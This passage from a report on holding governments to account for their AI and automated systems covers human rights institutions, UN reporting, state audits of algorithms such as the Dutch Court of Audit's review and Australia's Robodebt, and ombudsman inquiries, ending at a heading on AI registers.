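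Someone also has to read raw records, as with the published emissions data, but a sample can be enough. If the province had drawn 400 complaints at random from the prefecture's full list, about 22 would have accused the prefecture government itself. The province would have expected about 12 if the reports it received had been a fair selection. A difference that large would very rarely happen by chance.

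### Records that outsiders can see

An outside measurement can expose a false record even if every official in the chain agrees on it. In October 2012 the US embassy in Beijing reported hazardous air on Twitter, and tens of thousands of Chinese people saw the readings on their phones. The same day, the city's environmental bureau called the pollution "slight". According to Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public*, the two were partly measuring different pollutants, but without the embassy's figures, few residents would have known about the discrepancy.

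For wrongly refused benefits, the nearest equivalent to satellite monitoring is probably a household survey, in which interviewers visit randomly chosen families and compare what they received with what they were entitled to. Surveys can find families who never complained and cases that never entered the log. But interviewers need permission to work in the country, and families may hesitate to tell a stranger that the state has treated them unfairly. Surveys are also too small to find an error that affects one household in several thousand, and they are of little use for checking police systems because people on a watchlist usually do not know they are on it.

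Governments can also withdraw data that proved embarrassing or useful to outsiders. Fisman and colleagues traced the monitoring firms' contracts through a public procurement database that went back to 2015. In 2024 the finance ministry's platform limited public access to the most recent three years, so an outsider starting today could not look up the contracts they studied. Groups that rely on official data about government AI would benefit from downloading it as it appears.

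Automatic records do little against abuse that the leadership has ordered, because the leadership controls the server. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log would help somewhat. The fingerprint reveals nothing about any family, and the ministry cannot take it back once newspapers or foreign archives have copied it. The ministry could still refuse to release the log, but if an insider leaked a copy, anyone could recompute the fingerprints and establish that the ministry's own system had produced it. Pan and Chen could not do this for the emails from J. Prefecture.

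## Cross-country statistics on human rights institutions and international reporting

The leaked emails came from one prefecture and the altered air readings from one country, so they cannot show whether an ombudsman, or a critical report from Geneva, generally leads a government to treat people better. To find out, sociologists and political scientists compare many countries over decades. Their data mostly cover torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, which outside observers have graded for most countries since around 1980, and do not cover software.

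### How the comparisons work

Researchers build a table with a row for every country in every year. Each row contains a score for how badly the government treated people that year, whether the country had an ombudsman, whether the UN had condemned it, and facts such as its income and whether it was at war. The researchers then compare the change in scores in countries that set up an ombudsman with the change elsewhere over the same years. Suppose abuse scores run from 0 to 8, and the average falls from 4.0 to 3.4 in countries that created an ombudsman and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 0.3 points.

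Comparing how abuse changed in countries that created an ombudsman and countries that didn't gives the ombudsman's effect only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and governments don't create ombudsmen at random. A government that replaces a dictatorship may open a human rights commission in the same year that it closes the secret prisons, and the estimate of the commission's effect would then include the effect of closing the prisons. Estimates of the effect of criticism from abroad are probably biased the other way. If rights groups write more about countries that are getting worse, abuse will often be higher after a critical report even when the report did no harm. Researchers can adjust for earlier abuse, income and war, but their data don't show what a government was planning.

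The scores are based on reports of abuse, and a new complaints office produces more reports. If police torture 1,000 people a year and observers hear of 10% of the cases, they record 100. If an ombudsman's office then opens, torture falls to 750 cases, and observers hear of 20% of them, they record 150. Recorded abuse has risen by 50% even though real abuse has fallen by 25%. The same would happen with wrongly stopped benefits, so if complaints about a scoring system rise in the first years after a complaints office opens, that is weak evidence that the system has become worse.

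### What human rights institutions achieve

A national human rights institution is a public body that a state sets up by law to protect and promote human rights. Some are commissions with several members, and many others, including those of Poland, Peru and Namibia, are ombudsmen.

Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez (2013) studied the effects of human rights institutions using data from 1981 to 2004. They found that torture, killings and similar abuses declined in the long run after a country created one, but civil and political rights did not improve. In a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, Ramirez compares the institutions to a workplace sexual harassment policy. Reported incidents may rise at first because people feel more able to come forward, and fall later once behaviour changes.

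The split between the two kinds of rights makes sense if police torture is often local abuse that a country's leaders may be willing to let an ombudsman investigate, while limits on parties and elections are usually the leaders' own policy. But the data cannot show who ordered each violation, and some governments do order torture.

Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, used statistics and qualitative evidence to study which features make human rights institutions effective. Formal safeguards, meaning protections written into an institution's rules, helped a great deal, even in authoritarian countries. That is somewhat surprising, since an autocrat can ignore a law that protects an ombudsman. One possible reason is that having to break the law openly deters rulers.

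The power to handle complaints was particularly useful, and Linos and Pegram explain that it helps an institution build broad support. An ombudsman who has recovered pensions for several thousand families has people in every district who would notice if the office closed, while a body that only advises ministers has few supporters outside the capital. Complaints about government AI could add to that support if the office can win some of them, because benefit systems affect many people who have never thought of themselves as victims of a rights violation.

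A government that gives an ombudsman strong legal powers is probably more willing to be criticised than one that does not, so part of the benefit in this comparison may come from that willingness. If a reformer persuaded a reluctant government to copy the law, the effect would probably be smaller than the comparison implies.

### Grading the institutions

The safeguards have spread partly because the institutions grade one another. Their worldwide association, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), measures them against the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. The Principles cover matters such as an institution's powers, the variety of its members and how they are chosen. According to a document of the UN Human Rights Council, the grading sub-committee consists of four A-rated institutions, one each from Africa, the Americas, Asia and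 the Pacific, and Europe. It recommends a grade to the alliance's governing bureau. An A means full compliance and allows an institution to speak in its own name at the Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body on human rights. A B means only partial compliance.

In November 2024, GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) listed 91 institutions with an A grade and 27 with a B. The grade describes the institution rather than the country. Both of Belgium's institutions had a B, while those of Qatar, Rwanda and Egypt had an A.

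The sub-committee rarely lowers a grade immediately. It may postpone its decision, order a special review or recommend a downgrade, after which the institution normally has a year to improve.

| Country | First warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Special review ordered, March 2014 | B from May 2016 |
| Nicaragua | Decision postponed, November 2016 | B from March 2019 |
| Azerbaijan | Downgrade recommended, March 2017 | B from May 2018 |
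| Hungary | Decision postponed, October 2019 | B from March 2022 |
| Sri Lanka | Special review ordered, June 2021 | B from October 2022, A again in 2024 |
| India | Decision postponed, March 2023 | Downgrade recommended in March 2025, still an A in October 2026 |
| Egypt | Decision postponed, October 2023 | Downgrade recommended in late 2024, A kept in 2025 |
| Iraq | Special review ordered, early 2024 | Downgrade recommended in late 2024 and again in October 2025 |

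In Venezuela, Nicaragua and Hungary, more than two years passed between the first warning and the lower grade. Nicaragua's downgrade took effect eleven months after its government began putting down mass protests by force. A process this slow can record an institution's decline but is unlikely to stop it. Some rulers abolish the institution. The alliance suspended Afghanistan's commission in July 2022 because it no longer existed, and recommended the immediate suspension of Niger's in October 2023, three months after a military coup.

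India's case shows what the sub-committee looks for. ISHR's *India's national human rights institution is failing its responsibilities* (2026), a statement by a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders, reports that the commission relies on police officers on loan from the government to investigate abuses, including those by police. The commission has proposed internal rules that would allow other investigators, but its website still describes an all-police investigation division. The government also appoints a former civil servant to run the commission's staff. If such a commission received a complaint about police use of face recognition, a police officer would examine the system.

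Other institutions can support one that is under review. When India's commission challenged the recommendation to downgrade it, its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe supported it, according to a statement by rights groups that Human Rights Watch (2025) published. Rwanda's own review was on hold at the time. The alliance rejected the challenge in December 2025 and later postponed the final review to November 2026. *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Bhuyan, an Indian Supreme Court judge, said in a lecture on 4 December that the alliance had accepted the downgrade, though he may have meant the decision of the previous December.

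The lecture was about killings by police, and Bhuyan cited the recommendation as evidence that the commission was in decline. A poor grade can therefore give critics at home an argument that a government finds hard to dismiss as partisan. But this depends on someone like a Supreme Court judge being able to make the argument in public, and on the press reporting it.

A good grade is useful to the government. When Egypt's council kept its A, it announced that the decision reflected international recognition of Egypt's efforts on human rights (NCHR, 2025). Rights groups objected in *Civil Society Organizations Question GANHRI's Continued "A Status" Accreditation* that the decision seemed to rest largely on draft amendments to the law that nobody outside the process had seen. In Burundi, the sub-committee recommended a downgrade, but a year later, after the commission's president had fled the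 country, a UN special rapporteur was still calling for a review of the commission's A (*Special Rapporteur on Burundi*, 2025).

Some warnings seem to lead to reform. Sri Lanka's commission regained its A status within two years and Thailand's after about six, though Sri Lanka's recovery may have been due to the protests that drove its president from office in 2022. The Paris Principles don't cover whether an institution's staff can examine software, so an institution can deserve its A status and still be unable to investigate a scoring system.

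### How governments report to the UN

A state that joins one of the main UN human rights treaties agrees to report, usually every few years, to a committee of independent experts. The committee sends written questions, and rights groups submit their own accounts. Officials then answer the experts' questions in Geneva, and the committee publishes its conclusions. It cannot enforce them, and many states submit their reports years late.

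In the periodic review, which every UN member undergoes about every five years, other governments question the state under review and make recommendations, and the state decides which to accept. According to GANHRI's *NHRIs in the UPR*, which covers a session in 2026, delegations advised Nepal to ensure the independence of its human rights commission and Rwanda to strengthen its own. Friendly governments can spend their few minutes of speaking time on praise.

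Special rapporteurs are unpaid experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to follow one country or one subject. They can write to any government and publish the letter, but they need an invitation to visit. In February 2026 several of them called for independent inquiries into hundreds of alleged extrajudicial killings in India. ISHR reports that the call has not been met.

A ministry that reports to a treaty committee on its welfare system can describe its data protection law at length without mentioning the AI model it uses. The committee will ask about the model only if a local group has heard of it, and local groups learn of such systems from reporters, court cases and leaks, which are scarce in these countries. A question from the committee can still help, because the ministry must either answer it or refuse in public. A false answer stays on record, and anyone who later obtains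 the ministry's files can check it against them.

Creamer and Simmons (2020) argue in *The Proof is in the Process* that reporting is valuable because it is repeated. Earlier research had linked repeated reporting on torture to less torture, and they propose four ways this could happen. Officials who appear before the review committee may come to accept its standards. Ministries learn to collect the data they need for the next report. Activists and members of parliament use the review to press for change, and the committees' conclusions gradually make the law more precise.

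Two of these should still work in a closed autocracy. A ministry that must report every four years on how many welfare decisions its software got wrong would have to start counting them, and its minister might take an interest in the figures. The activists' part depends on people being able to campaign without going to prison, and legal conclusions matter most where a judge will apply them. States that report punctually and thoroughly probably also differ in other ways from those that send brief reports years late, so the link between reporting and better treatment may partly reflect those differences.

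### What follows publicity

Rights groups and foreign media can publish without a government's invitation. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to test whether governments behave better after such publicity, known as "naming and shaming".

She measured criticism from three sources. She counted the press releases and background reports that Amnesty International published on each country each year, more than 13,000 in all. She also measured coverage of human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and recorded whether the UN Commission on Human Rights, the forerunner of today's Human Rights Council, had passed a resolution against the country. A combined index counted how many of the three sources had criticised a country.

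She also measured two kinds of abuse. The first, "political terror", covers murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, and is scored from 0 to 8 using the US State Department's annual reports. The second covers abuses of political rights, such as fair elections and room for opposition parties, and is scored from 0 to 6 using Freedom House ratings. She then estimated how criticism in one year was related to abuse in the next, controlling for earlier abuse, income, population, war, democracy and membership of two UN treaties.

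Terror did not fall after criticism, and some estimates showed a rise. Countries that attracted more publicity from Amnesty had slightly more terror the following year. The combined index had no statistically significant link to terror after one year, but after five years each additional source of criticism was associated with about 0.2 points more terror. Political rights tended to improve slightly, but in the main analysis the improvement could be due to chance. After ten years neither link was statistically significant. Neither democracies nor countries that had joined the treaties did better than other countries after criticism.

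Hafner-Burton gives two explanations for the mixed pattern. Some governments want to improve but find it easier to pass an election law than to control every prison guard. Others substitute one abuse for another, holding the election foreigners asked for but having voters beaten so that the result does not change.

General Sani Abacha, who seized power in Nigeria in 1993, jailed critics and hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners in 1995. Amnesty International, the Western press and the UN criticised his government. It released a video and a book called "Not in Our Character", staged supposedly spontaneous rallies in its own support, and held local elections while terrorising people to keep them from voting. Olusegun Obasanjo, elected after Abacha's death, opened inquiries into past abuses and dismissed senior officers. Political rights improved a great deal, but ethnic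 and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few months, and his government could not disarm the groups involved.

The statistics cannot show which explanation applies where, and Hafner-Burton says causation is hard to establish. A criticised government might have used still more terror without the criticism. Worse governments also attract more criticism, so she looked for factors that affect publicity but not abuse, such as the size of a country's army. These factors predicted criticism only weakly in the terror analysis, and she advises particular caution with that result. An army's size may well affect repression directly, which would also undermine the method.

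Severity of abuse is only one factor in which countries critics target. In 2000, Amnesty's ten main targets included only three of the eleven countries with the worst possible terror score (China, Russia and Sierra Leone), but also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Earlier studies that Hafner-Burton cites found that Amnesty wrote more about powerful countries and those with Western military aid. A government scoring system in a small, poor country may therefore go without foreign attention for years, however many people it harms.

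Later research has mostly looked for the conditions under which publicity works. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* summarises a study that used Reuters news reports to record what rights organisations demanded of which government and when. Publicity alone did not improve matters, but it reduced physical abuse when rights groups were also active inside the country, or when other governments and organisations added pressure. A lender such as the World Bank could add pressure in Jordan, where it finances a welfare programme that ranks families by algorithm. An essay in Public Seminar warns that criticism can provoke defiance, and that much depends on the relationship between critic and target. In its example, an American senator proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy after a dissident, and some people in China responded by proposing a "Snowden Street" for the American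 one. Snyder (2019) concludes that social science offers "at best tenuous support" for a shaming strategy.

Substitution is a serious concern with government AI because governments can often respond to critics with documents instead of changes in practice. Within months of a foreign report on face recognition, a ministry can adopt an ethics code or publish an incomplete register while the police go on using the cameras. The police can also switch off the cameras and trace protesters through their phones, which would look like a success in a follow-up report that covers only face recognition. Substitution is less of a risk when the criticism is of a faulty benefits model, since a government that never meant to refuse benefits to the affected families has no reason to find another way to refuse them.

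### Reporting duties on AI

Governments have begun to accept international commitments on AI. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, and countries outside Europe can join. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Too few had done so by the end of 2025.

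Each party must report on how it applies the treaty within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which can hold hearings and make recommendations but has no inspectors. Each country designates its own body to supervise particular systems. The treaty requires that body to be independent, but where the press and courts are weak, the independence of national institutions is in doubt.

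Parties also need not apply the treaty to AI that protects their national security interests, although such uses must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. A government that treats protest as a security threat could argue that Glukhin's arrest in the Moscow metro fell under the national security exemption. Russia could not have joined as a member because it was expelled in 2022, and China took no part in the negotiations.

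UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. To help countries apply it, UNESCO offers a readiness assessment, in which national experts complete a long questionnaire on a country's laws, economy, education, research and infrastructure. Dozens of governments, including autocracies such as Morocco, have agreed to take part. The published result may show that a country has no data protection law or no body to supervise AI. The assessment does not measure how often a ministry's software is wrong. UNESCO has a separate form for assessing the ethics of a single system, but the agency that buys or runs the system fills it in.

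In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research on the risks and benefits of AI, and the dialogue lets governments and others exchange views. Both cover only non-military uses, and neither takes complaints from the public or can demand a government's records.

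None of these arrangements is therefore responsible for examining a particular government's system. The older procedures have occasionally done so. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent a Dutch court a brief on SyRI, software that combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The government had kept the risk model secret. In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, and the government stopped using it. Unlike Alston, the UN human rights office had no independent court to persuade when it described police data systems in its 2022 report on Xinjiang.

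## Examinations of government AI by auditors and ombudsmen

A state auditor can demand the contract and records for a ministry's software, and an ombudsman can call for the file of anyone who complains, whereas a treaty committee in Geneva can only ask the ministry questions. Few auditors or ombudsmen have yet used these powers on government AI, and most of those who did asked about plans and paperwork.

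### Twelve auditors ask whether governments are ready

Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve state audit institutions put the same list of questions to their governments. Israel's State Comptroller led the work, and the others came from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. EUROSAI, the association of European state auditors, published the results in March 2026 as *Parallel Audit on AI*.

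The institutions voted on nine topics and turned them into 92 questions. Nineteen are about the national AI strategy and nineteen about regulation. The rest cover budgets, computing power, data sharing, security, staff, software for the local language and government projects. The twelve questions on projects include how many ministries use AI and whether productivity has risen. None of the 92 questions covers how often a system is wrong. The auditors therefore examined whether governments were prepared for AI and did not test any system. Not every institution got an answer to every question, so each figure is based on answers from five to ten countries.

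Six of eight governments had guidelines on problems such as bias and discrimination, but only two of nine required developers to check a system for bias before officials used it. Seven of nine reported that AI had made the public sector more productive. Only four of nine had a way to evaluate their AI projects, so at least three reported productivity gains but no way to measure them. Of the six that listed their criteria for judging projects, five included productivity or workload and two included accuracy.

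EUROSAI also reprints several national reports, which are more concrete. Lithuania's auditors surveyed 163 public bodies and looked more closely at 22 that were running AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 had not assessed the risks, none had carried out an impact assessment, and only one had a procedure for recording where its data came from. Estonia's auditors found that a ministry's list of more than 130 AI projects included many that specialists did not regard as AI.

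North Macedonia's auditors found that a state innovation fund had put €6.1 million into 48 projects with AI elements between 2018 and 2023, and that no public body was using any of them. The government had also spent €150,000 on ADA, a digital assistant for investors launched in 2023. ADA no longer works, partly because nobody renewed its maintenance contract. Auditors can find this out from invoices and a web browser, even if they can't read code.

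The collection has no national report from Albania or Romania, and the joint chapters mostly give percentages without naming countries, so readers cannot tell what those two governments answered. In September 2025, while the audit was under way, Albania's prime minister named an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement. The auditors had set their questions more than a year earlier, and none of those questions would have led anyone to test Diella.

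Audits of preparedness also tend to favour more use of AI. The Estonian auditors listed data protection rules among the obstacles to new projects, and the Lithuanian auditors warned that the public sector could miss opportunities. Both points may be correct, but a well-prepared ministry can still run a model that wrongly refuses benefits to families.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court had drawn one up in 2021 after consulting many public bodies.

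The requirements cover four areas: governance (who is responsible, and whether anyone monitors the results), the model and its data, privacy, and IT management (who can open or change the system). The Court treats ethical principles such as fairness as part of all four. Auditors scored each algorithm question by question and failed it if a high risk remained on even one important point.

| Public body | What the algorithm does | Result |
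|---|---|---|
| Driving test agency | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Pass |
| Fines agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Pass |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that need checking | Pass |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for Covid aid to businesses | Fail, mainly on IT management |
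| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps assess claims for rent benefit | Fail, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess claims for the state pension | Fail, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Fail on several points |
| Migration directorate | Searches for foreigners who have already registered | Fail on several points |
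| Identity data agency | Checks the quality of passport photos | Fail on several points |

The Court picked algorithms that affect many people and that it thought most likely to have problems, so six failures out of nine do not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are defective. Most of the nine were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply the rules of a benefit. Only three learned from data or scored applications by risk, and all three failed.

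A fail on bias meant that the organisation had not looked for bias. The Court wrote that it could not rule out that some algorithms treated certain groups unfairly, but it did not establish that any of them did. The Court also could not say whether the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had refused the right applications for Covid aid. The agency approved low-risk applications automatically and sent high-risk ones to an official, but it never analysed the differences between what companies had applied for and what they received. Auditors could have checked the decisions by deciding a sample of applications again, as in the sample audit of a benefits agency.

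An outside supplier built and maintained the passport photo software, and the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency could not check whether the software still worked properly, so its staff could give the auditors little help. Such dependence is common. Among the nine governments that told EUROSAI who develops their software for the local language, five relied on an outside provider, three shared the work with one, and only one did it alone. An auditor's right to see a ministry's records is much less useful if the ministry never obtained the relevant records from the supplier.

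The Court examined only algorithms in use, so it left out the risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, which the tax administration had switched off in July 2020. The Court had first considered including the model, and it noted that officials needed more staff to check applications without it. Limiting an audit to systems in use makes sense if the aim is to fix current systems, but a ministry can avoid such an audit by retiring a system once it attracts attention.

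### What followed in the Netherlands

The junior minister for digitisation promised immediate action after the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of nine government algorithms did not meet basic requirements. The Court's press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict that promise. The police argued that the Court had judged them by the EU's general data protection rules, although a separate Dutch law governs police data and, in their view, did not require an impact assessment for the audited system.

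Two years later the Court counted the central government's AI systems. It found 433 that the government was using or had tested, 120 of them in regular use, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Public bodies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register.

The police system, CAS, stayed in use for three and a half years after it failed the audit. It divided each police district into squares of 125 by 125 metres and used recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby to estimate the chance of burglary or other common crimes in each. In their Algorithm Register entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the police give their own evaluation as the reason for phasing it out from 1 December 2025. The newspaper NRC then reported that they had dropped it quietly, and a member of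 parliament sent the justice minister ten questions.

In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (van Weel, 2026), the minister replied that the practical value of CAS had been unclear, that it no longer met current standards, and that repairing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He wrote that the police had adjusted the system several times, partly because of concerns from groups such as Amnesty International, and did not mention the audit. The audit may still have contributed to the decision to drop CAS, since the police began to tighten their internal checks on algorithms after it. The Court had full access, published everything and reported to a parliament that could question the minister, yet it could not get the system switched off or repaired quickly. An auditor whose findings go only to a president's office would depend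 on that office to act on them.

### Robodebt and the ombudsman

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Software compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or similar proof, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

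Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the tax year, flag 13 fortnights as having undeclared income, and bill her for part of her benefits. The software did not learn from data, so it was simpler than most government AI, but it raised more debts than any staff of caseworkers could have.

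After many complaints over the Christmas holidays of 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal administration, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and published a report in April. His office found that the department's letters were confusing and left out its helpline number, and that some people struggled to find payslips from years earlier. It also found that the department had not worked out how many debts were likely to be too high. The ombudsman recommended clearer letters, more help and a proper evaluation, and the department agreed.

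But the government could also quote one sentence of the report in its defence. After examining the rules in the software, the office was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it raised them. This was true only in the narrow sense that the software did the sum correctly. The report did not address whether the law allowed the department to raise a debt from averaged income.

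Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. When the ombudsman began to ask questions, the department obtained new advice that treated averaging as acceptable as a last resort. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the two departments had misled the ombudsman's office. It also criticised how much the department under investigation had influenced the wording of the ombudsman's report.

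The ombudsman already had the legal power to demand documents, but could only demand those it knew existed. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on department heads and their staff to help the ombudsman, powers of access like those of the national auditor, and a log of all the ombudsman's dealings with a department under investigation. The log would make it harder for a department to edit a report about itself unnoticed.

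A tribunal and a court did better than the ombudsman. In March 2017, a month before his report, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings and the department did not appeal, so the scheme continued. It ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid. By then the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Without an independent court, the ombudsman's finding that the debts were accurate might have remained the official view.

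Investigators could have found the error without a data scientist by drawing a hundred debts at random, asking the employers for the actual pay dates and recalculating the benefits by hand. A lawyer from outside both departments could have checked the law. Like the Dutch ombudsman in the childcare case, the office was good at finding problems that complainants could see, such as bad letters, but much weaker at finding what only the department knew.

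### Asking before a system is in use

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints against the institutions of the European Union. In March 2024 she opened an inquiry on her own initiative into AI at the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law. The Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* describes three systems. One would summarise hundreds of thousands of public comments on proposed laws, another would search the files in competition cases, and the third would help staff draft replies to complaints that a member state had broken EU law.

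Her office sent written questions, received answers in July 2024 and met Commission officials in September. All three systems were still in development or procurement, so there were no decisions to check, and her office did not test the systems. It relied on what the Commission told it, as the Australian ombudsman had relied on the department.

The timing had an advantage, however, because a system is cheaper to change before an agency has built its work around it, and officials have fewer past mistakes to hide. The European Ombudsman suggested that the Commission consider a register of its AI systems, consult the public before projects are finished, and consider telling people when AI has helped to write a reply. She also questioned the Commission's assurance that staff would keep control. Officials who check a system cannot be expected to repeat all of its reasoning, because that would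 use up the time it saves. Staff therefore need training, and their instructions should encourage them to depart from the software's suggestions.

The Commission may ignore the European Ombudsman's suggestions. It had told her office that it was not obliged to consult outsiders on how it uses technology. Many of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will in principle apply to the EU's administration only from 2030.

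### Ombudsmen where courts are weak

No ombudsman in an autocracy appears to have published an investigation of a specific government AI system. Some may have raised cases privately, but few people complain about a score they never see. An ombudsman also has to be willing to confront the government, and that depends heavily on who appointed them.

The nearest case comes from Poland, a democracy whose highest courts had come under political control. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to score unemployed people and sort them into three groups, the third of which could get little help. The Polish ombudsman challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had by then filled with its own nominees. In June 2018 the Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, not a minister's regulation, had to set the rules on which personal data the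 scheme used. The government abolished the scoring in 2019.

An ombudsman can therefore win even before a captured court, but this was an easy case for the judges. The previous government had introduced the scoring, so a ruling against the scoring did not embarrass the party that had chosen most of the judges. The ombudsman also won on a point of legal form and did not have to show that any score was wrong.

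### Who can read the code

State auditors are short of technical staff almost everywhere. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, based on consultations with 15 audit institutions, lists limited technical expertise among their main difficulties. In the United States, fewer than 1% of graduates who specialise in AI take a government job, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025).

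The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) supports auditors in poorer countries on behalf of INTOSAI, the worldwide association of state audit institutions. According to IDI's *Work Stream Annual Report 2025 Relevant SAIs* (2026), 56 auditors have completed its training in technology audits, and 21 institutions, about one in nine of INTOSAI's members, have published reports on how their governments use technology. These reports cover technology in general, so fewer institutions will have dealt with AI.

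Some auditors think the lack of specialists matters less than it seems. At INTOSAI's 2025 congress in Egypt, Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, argued that AI systems are IT systems, which auditors already know how to examine. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* lists questions to ask about a system: why the government introduced it, whether its assumptions were reasonable, whether anyone can explain how it works, and whether anyone has dealt with bias. The audit offices of Norway, Germany, the United Kingdom, Brazil, the Netherlands and Finland have published a free guide to auditing machine learning.

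The Dutch results partly support him. Three of the six failures came mainly from weak control over who could open or change a system, which any competent IT auditor can check. Robodebt's faults were in the law and in simple arithmetic. But auditors need someone who can do the statistics to find out whether a model makes more mistakes with migrants than with citizens. An institution with two or three such people could borrow others from abroad, provided its government allowed foreigners to see the data.

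### Who appoints the auditor

Technical skill is of little use to auditors who can lose their jobs over a finding. In the Netherlands, parliament nominates the members of the Court of Audit, who serve until retirement age. Israel's parliament elects the State Comptroller. In 2021 the World Bank scored the state audit institutions of 118 countries on ten points, including how the head is appointed, who sets the budget, whether auditors choose their own subjects and whether they can see all the records they need. Only Seychelles and South Africa met all ten.

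The index is now five years old, and conditions have probably worsened since, judging by the World Justice Project's 2025 figures, which showed oversight institutions losing independence in most countries. The index also gives much weight to legal provisions, which can differ from practice. In Egypt, the president appoints the head of the national audit body, the Accountability State Authority. Hisham Geneina, who held the post, said in late 2015 that corruption had cost the country some 600 billion Egyptian pounds. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi dismissed him in March 2016 under a decree Sisi had issued the year before, and a court later convicted Geneina of spreading false news. Any successor considering an audit of a police face recognition system would have Geneina's case in mind.

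Some audit institutions can act on their own findings. Genaro-Moya and colleagues note that the audit courts of Spain, France and Morocco can order the recovery of misspent public money. In Morocco, an autocracy, the audit court could therefore in principle make an official repay what the state spent on a useless AI contract. Elsewhere, auditors depend on others to act. The Supreme Audit Institution of Albania's *Monthly newsletter March 2026* (2026) cites an international budget survey that found governments in Albania's region still struggle to carry out audit recommendations.

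### Egypt and the United Arab Emirates

Two autocracies have become prominent in international work on AI and audit. Mohamed El-Faisal Youssef, who heads Egypt's audit body, chairs INTOSAI and led the discussion of AI at its 2025 congress. The chair passes to the institution that hosts the congress, so holding it is not evidence of that institution's independence. In February 2026, experts from more than 20 countries met in Abu Dhabi to discuss AI in state audit. The State Comptroller of Israel reports that the UAE Accountability Authority hosted the conference, where the parallel audit by the twelve institutions was also presented. The Authority answers to the country's president.

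Neither body appears to have published an examination of its own government's AI, though both governments use a good deal of it and the Emirates have one of the world's most ambitious programmes for AI in public services. An auditor risks little by hosting a conference on auditing AI, but could end their career by publishing the error rate of an AI system used by their own country's police.

International discussion has mostly been about auditors using AI. The Egyptian institution surveyed more than 60 of its counterparts for the congress, and Du reports that 92% thought AI could improve audit results and 90% planned to use it. In Kenya, a pilot system reviews the financial statements of more than 9,000 public bodies, doing in three to five seconds a job that used to take between half an hour and several days. Indian auditors have used AI to estimate tree growth on plantations they could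 not reach and to find bidders for government contracts who shared an internet address. The exception was Norway's audit office, which had examined AI in the country's central government. Its finding was again about preparedness, as it concluded that the conditions for large-scale use were not yet in place.

Tools like India's could help a ruler catch local abuse, for example by flagging bidders who share an address and may be colluding with an official. Auditors who learn to build such tools also learn most of what they need to test a ministry's AI model. In Cairo or Abu Dhabi, the president could already ask them to run such tests, and could keep the results secret.

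## Studies of registers and internal records of government AI

Auditors cannot test a ministry's AI model unless they know it exists, and public bodies do not always know which systems they run. In 2025 Chile's agricultural development institute replied to an information request that it was still working out which of its systems were automated. The request came from the Consejo para la Transparencia, which oversees the country's freedom of information law and wanted to see what an ordinary citizen would receive (*Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica*, 2026). Several governments now publish registers of the systems they use, while China also has records that only officials can read.

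### One entry from Canada's register

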